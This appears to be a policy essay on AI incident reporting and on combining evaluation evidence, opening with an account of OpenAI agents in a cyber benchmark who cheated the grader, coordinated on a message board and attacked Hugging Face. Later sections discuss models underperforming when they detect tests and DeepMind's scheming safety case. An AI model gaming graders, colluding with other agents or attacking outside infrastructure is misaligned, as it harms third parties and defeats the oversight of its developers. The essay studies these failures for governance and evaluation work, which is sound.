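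ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

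METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account of the incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. One of the investigators wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used the message board (Greenblatt, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

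Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later another security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

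OpenAI's monitoring had therefore produced warnings, but nobody connected them. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that led to the discovery. The company accepts that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. More monitoring would not have solved this problem, because the June team had already found the message board and still let the test continue.

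OpenAI had also switched off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full cyber abilities. In one of these safeguards, a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later tested this safeguard on records of the attack. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. With the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the original level. These results are encouraging about the released product, but OpenAI obtained them after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

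### Whether anyone had to report it

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident, but it is less clear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future incidents.

A similar incident could go unreported for two reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting when a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm. It is also disputed whether the duty to report covers models that are not on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, played a smaller part. If the research model had acted alone, the case for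 a duty to report would have been weaker.

Not all lawyers accept that the second gap exists. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also for Lawfare, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Code's signatories also commit to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development, but companies that have not signed the Code have made no such commitment.

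OpenAI's reporting has varied. It filed a report on the German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm. But when a Commission spokesman spoke to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. A regulator that learns of some incidents through formal reports and others by other means will struggle to compare or count them.

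American law requires even less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack arguably met some of these conditions, but it is far from clear that it met them all. California officials said it did not reach the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

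Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know before an investigation whether a model deceived anyone or whether the danger has grown. They would require a short report whenever an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure. This rule is better for correcting risk estimates, because an event that surprised the provider is evidence that its risk model was wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

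A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would have the same weakness. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap. Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August, after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a disclosure process. But Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that, as of late November, companies still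 decided how, when and what to report.

A report's value also depends on the quality of the investigation behind it. GovAI objects that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the weeks in May and June when OpenAI's staff saw the warnings and did not act on them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones.

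### Learning from use, and its limits

Supporters of staged release want providers to start with a few users and widen access as they gather evidence. The Code lists staged release as an example of a safeguard. The best reason for it is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, and say that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. A small release can reveal what a scenario left out while the provider can still limit the damage.

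Staged release works best for fairly common faults. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a first stage of 300,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If monitoring catches only a third of cases, the provider needs 900,000 conversations for the same chance of detecting one. The choice of first users also matters. Vetted customers will encounter a model's mistakes and undesirable behaviour, but they are the people least likely to use it for a crime, so a first stage without incidents provides little evidence about misuse after wider release.

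Learning from use is the wrong method for irreversible harms. A provider can refund a fraud victim and block the next fraud, but it can't take back an engineered virus. Staged release can still help by exposing near misses, but a provider can't justify releasing a model that might enable a pandemic to find out whether it does.

Once a provider publishes a model's parameters, it can monitor little of how people use the model. Anyone can run a copy on their own computer, where the provider has no logs, and remove the model's refusals. The provider can still watch forums and malware and collect reports from companies that host the model, but it cannot recall the copies if it finds that its estimate was too low. Open models also benefit defenders, and Hugging Face used them to investigate the attack. Because publication is permanent, a provider should allow a larger safety margin than for a model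 it can switch off, or first offer the model through its own servers and study how people use it.

Privacy limits monitoring even when the provider has the logs. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and a company that reads everything creates a privacy risk. Under some business contracts, the provider keeps no records, and Anthropic left such accounts out of Clio. Automated screening, with people reading only what it flags, is a reasonable compromise for serious risks. A provider that exempts some customers should say what share of use it cannot see, because its upper bounds do not apply to that share.

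Internal use is the monitoring gap that providers could close most easily. Developers run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, so Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover these models. The usual excuse for switching safeguards off is that they would lower the model's score in a capability test. This justifies turning off the safeguards that block the model's actions, but not those that alert a person when the model has left the test, since an alert can leave the score unchanged.

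## How to combine evidence that conflicts or overlaps

A few months after release, a provider may have benchmark scores, red-team reports, forecasts from an expert panel and usage data that it must combine into one estimate of each risk. The Code does not explain how. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem, and Jackson and colleagues found no principled way to weigh experiments, historical records and expert judgement together.

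### Different questions, shared blind spots

Suppose all four sources concern whether a model helps criminals break into company networks. The benchmark shows whether the model can solve set exercises. The red team shows whether a skilled person can get forbidden help from it. The panel gives an opinion on how much that help would matter to a criminal, and the usage data show what the provider has caught people doing.

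Many apparent conflicts in the evidence disappear once the analyst matches each result to the step of the risk model that it concerns. A high benchmark score and a log with no recorded misuse can both be correct, because a capable model may not have attracted criminals yet, or may have attracted only those who avoid detection. Red-team reports and uplift trials also often seem to conflict. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, and rarely measure what the same person could have done with a web search. A red team can therefore elicit harmful text from a model that gives no uplift over a web search.

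Agreement between sources can be more misleading than conflict. If a model underperforms whenever it detects signs of a test, benchmark and red-team results will both understate its ability, and a panel that has read those results will probably do the same. Usage data leave out whatever monitoring fails to detect. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) gives the example of a security control that detects 70% of attacks and always misses the other 30%. The missed attacks never appear in its logs, so the control will look almost perfect no matter how long the logging continues.

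Evidence from a single source can also overlap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer never intended. The company had run eleven tests of situational awareness, meaning a model's understanding of its own circumstances. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers did not count the tests as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

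*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard formula for discounting similar prompts. If *n* prompts come in families of *m* similar ones, and the answers within a family have a correlation of ρ, the prompts are worth about *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] unrelated ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts is worth about 153. By the same logic, if an expert sends a model 100 messages, each in response to its last answer, the whole conversation counts as one trial.

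### One clean result, then another

Bayes' rule shows how much overlap matters. If 100 of 1,000 models give dangerous uplift, the starting probability that any one of them is dangerous is 10%. If a red team misses the problem in 30% of the dangerous models and raises false alarms on 10% of the safe ones, it gets clean results for 30 dangerous models and 810 safe ones. The probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore 30 ÷ 840, or 3.6%.

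| Evidence | Dangerous models remaining | Safe models remaining | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One clean result | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| A second, independent clean result | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| A second clean result that partly overlaps | 21 | 729 | 2.8% |
| A second clean result that repeats the first | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |

In the last row, both teams use the same weak elicitation. The second team misses every dangerous model that the first team missed and raises the same false alarms. Its result can be predicted from the first team's, so it adds no evidence. In the row above, the second team catches 30% of the dangerous models that the first team missed, instead of 70%.

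*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) similarly proposes accumulating independent evidence but averaging dependent evidence, so two dependent estimates of 3.6% would still give 3.6%.

An outside evaluator who runs the provider's prompts through the provider's software is close to the case in the last row of the table. To add evidence about the model, the evaluator has to change the part of the provider's test that is most likely to have failed. If that part is elicitation, better tools, longer runs or fine-tuning might help, but new prompts in the same software may not. The evaluator should also state what its test had in common with the provider's, including the model version, time limit and grading method.

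More tests of the same kind eventually stop adding confidence, as Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) showed in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. If the software that shuts down a reactor works correctly in 4,603 test demands, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But if they are only 99% sure that the test demands resembled real ones, their doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%, and no number of further tests will bring it below 1%. A second argument with different assumptions, such as a proof that the program meets its specification, might reduce it further. Two independent arguments that each gave 90% confidence would together give 99%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think real arguments are unlikely to be fully independent.

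Most tests of AI models assume that the model is behaving normally. Kaur notes that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

The example also depends on knowing the 30% and the 90%. Testers can measure the first by trying their method on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. Measuring the second requires a similar check on models without the ability. If two red teams each break 90% of dangerous models, but one also breaks 10% of safe models and the other 85%, one clean result from the first team would lower the 10% starting estimate to 1.2%, while one from the second would lower it only to 6.9%.

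How low the estimate must go depends on how bad each mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, a provider that considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should release the model only if the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. Two independent clean results leave the odds at 1 to 81, so this provider needs a third.

### Prose, scores, worst cases and probabilities

Most providers combine their evidence in prose, as Anthropic did when it weighed expert ratings against the model's errors. A writer can explain why one source deserves more trust than another, which a formula can't do on its own. But a writer can also leave out an inconvenient source without readers noticing, and readers may interpret the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, people disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Quantifying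 Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*). Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

The reviewers of DeepMind's argument described the strength of the evidence in words instead of probabilities, because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and graded narrow and broad claims separately. The stealth tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy in those tasks, but only weak support to the broad claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in real use. Separating the two claims is probably more useful than the grades, since a provider can easily test the narrow claim and then announce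 the broad one.

A weighted score is simpler but hides disagreement between tests. Suppose a model scores 90 for safety on three tests and 20 on a fourth. With equal weights it gets 72.5, the same as a model that scores 72.5 on all four, although only the first has a clear weakness. If the three good scores come from near-copies of one test, that test counts three times. Missing evidence can also help the provider, because leaving out the fourth test raises the score to 90.

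The same model scores 20 under a worst-case rule. The rule suits irreversible harms, for which one confirmed route to disaster is enough, and it has the same purpose as a safety margin. But an extra test can never raise the score, so the rule gives a provider a reason to test less. It also magnifies false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 10% false-alarm rate, a safe model has a 65% chance of failing at least one. The provider should therefore run a fixed set of tests and try to reproduce a bad result before relying on it.

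Bayesian updating weights each result by its strength. With the red team from the table, an alarm is seven times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (70% against 10%), while a clean result is three times as likely for a safe one. One independent result of each kind would therefore not cancel out, but raise the probability of danger to 21%.

If a result is missing for reasons unrelated to the risk, the estimate doesn't change. But if providers of dangerous models are three times as likely to leave out their usage data as providers of safe ones, the omission alone raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 25%. The drawback is that somebody has to supply all these probabilities, and the analyst has to model how the evidence overlaps, for instance with a Bayesian network.

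### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, built from evidence and intermediate claims, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. DeepMind's safety case has two branches. In the first, the company argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. In the second, it argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

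In a safety case, disagreement is recorded as a "defeater", a specific reason to doubt a claim. Whoever writes the case has to answer it or justify accepting the risk that remains. Missing evidence shows up as a claim with no support. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found both problems in DeepMind's case. Against the first branch, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. They found no real evidence for the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. They could find these gaps only because DeepMind had published its argument, though it was unclear to them whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research.

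Assigning an overall probability to a safety case is harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven parts, all of which must hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, 90% confidence in each gives 48% confidence in the conclusion.

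Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply confidence in this way but no longer recommend it for general use, because it always gives a very low total and largely ignores the structure of the argument. If seven claims cover seven different dangers, doubt about any of them weakens the conclusion. But if two claims are separate grounds for the same conclusion, the second should increase confidence, and multiplication lowers it. Their new method uses different formulas for the two cases.

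A safety case is the best of these formats for exposing a weak argument, but its writers can only answer objections that someone has raised. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case may create a false sense of safety when risks are numerous or hard to model. It also does not have to estimate the size of the risk, although Murray and colleagues suggest using risk-model results as evidence in one.

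### The Systemic Risk Index

Choosing between an average and a worst-case rule can change a model's score greatly. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from September 2026 that lets users switch between the two rules. The dashboard sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks specified in the Code.

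The researchers tested 18 models on several altered versions of each item. They changed its wording, tone or framing, asked the model to reconsider its answer, and placed the request in an invented workplace with documents and earlier messages. They excluded answers to the original items from the final score because models may have seen those items in training. A higher score means safer behaviour. The average view uses all the scored answers, while the worst-case view averages only the lowest score for each item.

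| Model | Average | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | −14.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 | −18.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | −22.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | −36.59 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | −28.59 |

For each of the 18 models, the worst-case score was between 14.76 and 36.59 points below the average score. Llama and Gemma have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points lower than Gemma's. Someone choosing a model for public use would want to know this, because an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it.

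Part of the drop is arithmetic. If every item has five versions, a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each version safely will average 90 but answer all five safely on only 59% of items. A model that always fails the same 10% of items will score 90 under both rules. The difference between the two scores therefore measures inconsistency, and adding versions would widen it even if the models stayed the same.

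The index is a much weaker measure of risk than its name suggests. It contains no estimate of how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. Its coverage is uneven, and the researchers used judgement to decide which benchmarks represent which risk. A human rater found that 83% of a sample of altered items kept the original harm, but only half of the paraphrased manipulation items did. Under the worst-case rule, an item whose meaning has changed can determine the score. A single language model wrote the paraphrases and the workplace scenarios, so a weakness in its writing, such as artificial-looking scenarios, may affect all 19 benchmarks.

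The dashboard lets users adjust safety scores for capability, since a more capable model can do more harm. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. In an invented example, model A has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60, while model B has scores of 64 and 20. Model A leads by 88 to 64 at a weight of 0, but model B leads by 72 to 59 at a weight of 0.5. Letting users change the weight is useful because it shows that the ranking depends on an assumption, but it doesn't show which weight is right.

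Combining the four risks into one grade hides still more. In one view, Anthropic's scores of 85.7 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and 59.8 for manipulation contribute to an overall score of 73.5. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. For catastrophic risks it should, because being bad at propaganda does not reduce the danger of a model that helps to make a virus.

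The researchers acknowledge these limits, but users often missed them. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### A record that an outsider can retrace

Whichever method a provider chooses, outsiders need to see how it treated each source. A short record could show this by stating each claim and listing, for every source, the result, how independent it is of the others, the likely direction of any bias, the weight the provider gave it and what would change that weight.

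In this invented case, the claim is that a moderately skilled criminal group, once inside a hospital's network, is at least twice as likely to spread through it with the model as with ordinary tools. Incident records and experience with the previous model suggest a starting probability of 20% that the claim is true, or odds of 1 to 4. Each source multiplies the odds by its weight. A weight of 0.5 means that the source's result is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

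| Source and result | Independence | Likely bias | Weight | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark: the model solves 85% of hacking exercises | Its training data may include the tasks | Overstates the help | 2 | A much lower score on unpublished tasks |
| Provider's test on a replica network: no success in 20 runs | The provider built the network and software | Understates the help, because runs ended after two hours | 0.5 | Success in longer runs |
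| Outside evaluator's test: no success in 20 runs | Same network, software and time limit as the provider's | Understates the help for the same reason | 1 | A repeat with the evaluator's own software |
| Expert panel: six of eight believe the claim | The panel had seen the benchmark score | Unclear | 1.5 | Poor predictions of a later trial |
| Previous model's usage logs: no cases found | Separate from the tests | Understates the help, because criminals disguise requests | 1 | Proof that monitors find most planted cases |
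| Uplift trial: not done | None | None | 1 | Any result |

Multiplying the odds by all the weights gives odds of 3 to 8, or a probability of 27%. A provider that treated the outside test and the empty logs as new evidence, each halving the odds, would get 9%. If its limit were 10%, it would release the model because it had counted one weak test twice and trusted logs that were very unlikely to show the problem.

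The weights are judgements, which the analyst should set before seeing the results. Readers who disagree can substitute their own. A reader who thinks the panel added nothing to the benchmark would get 20%, which is still above the limit. The rows for tests should also give exact counts and define a trial. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

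The provider can also use the record to choose its next test. The evaluator could write its own software, allow longer runs, and first try the method on reference models. Suppose the method succeeds with 90% of the models that give this much help and 10% of those that do not. A failure with the provider's model would lower the estimate from 27% to 4%, and a success would raise it to 77%. Another 20 runs with the old software would leave it at 27%.
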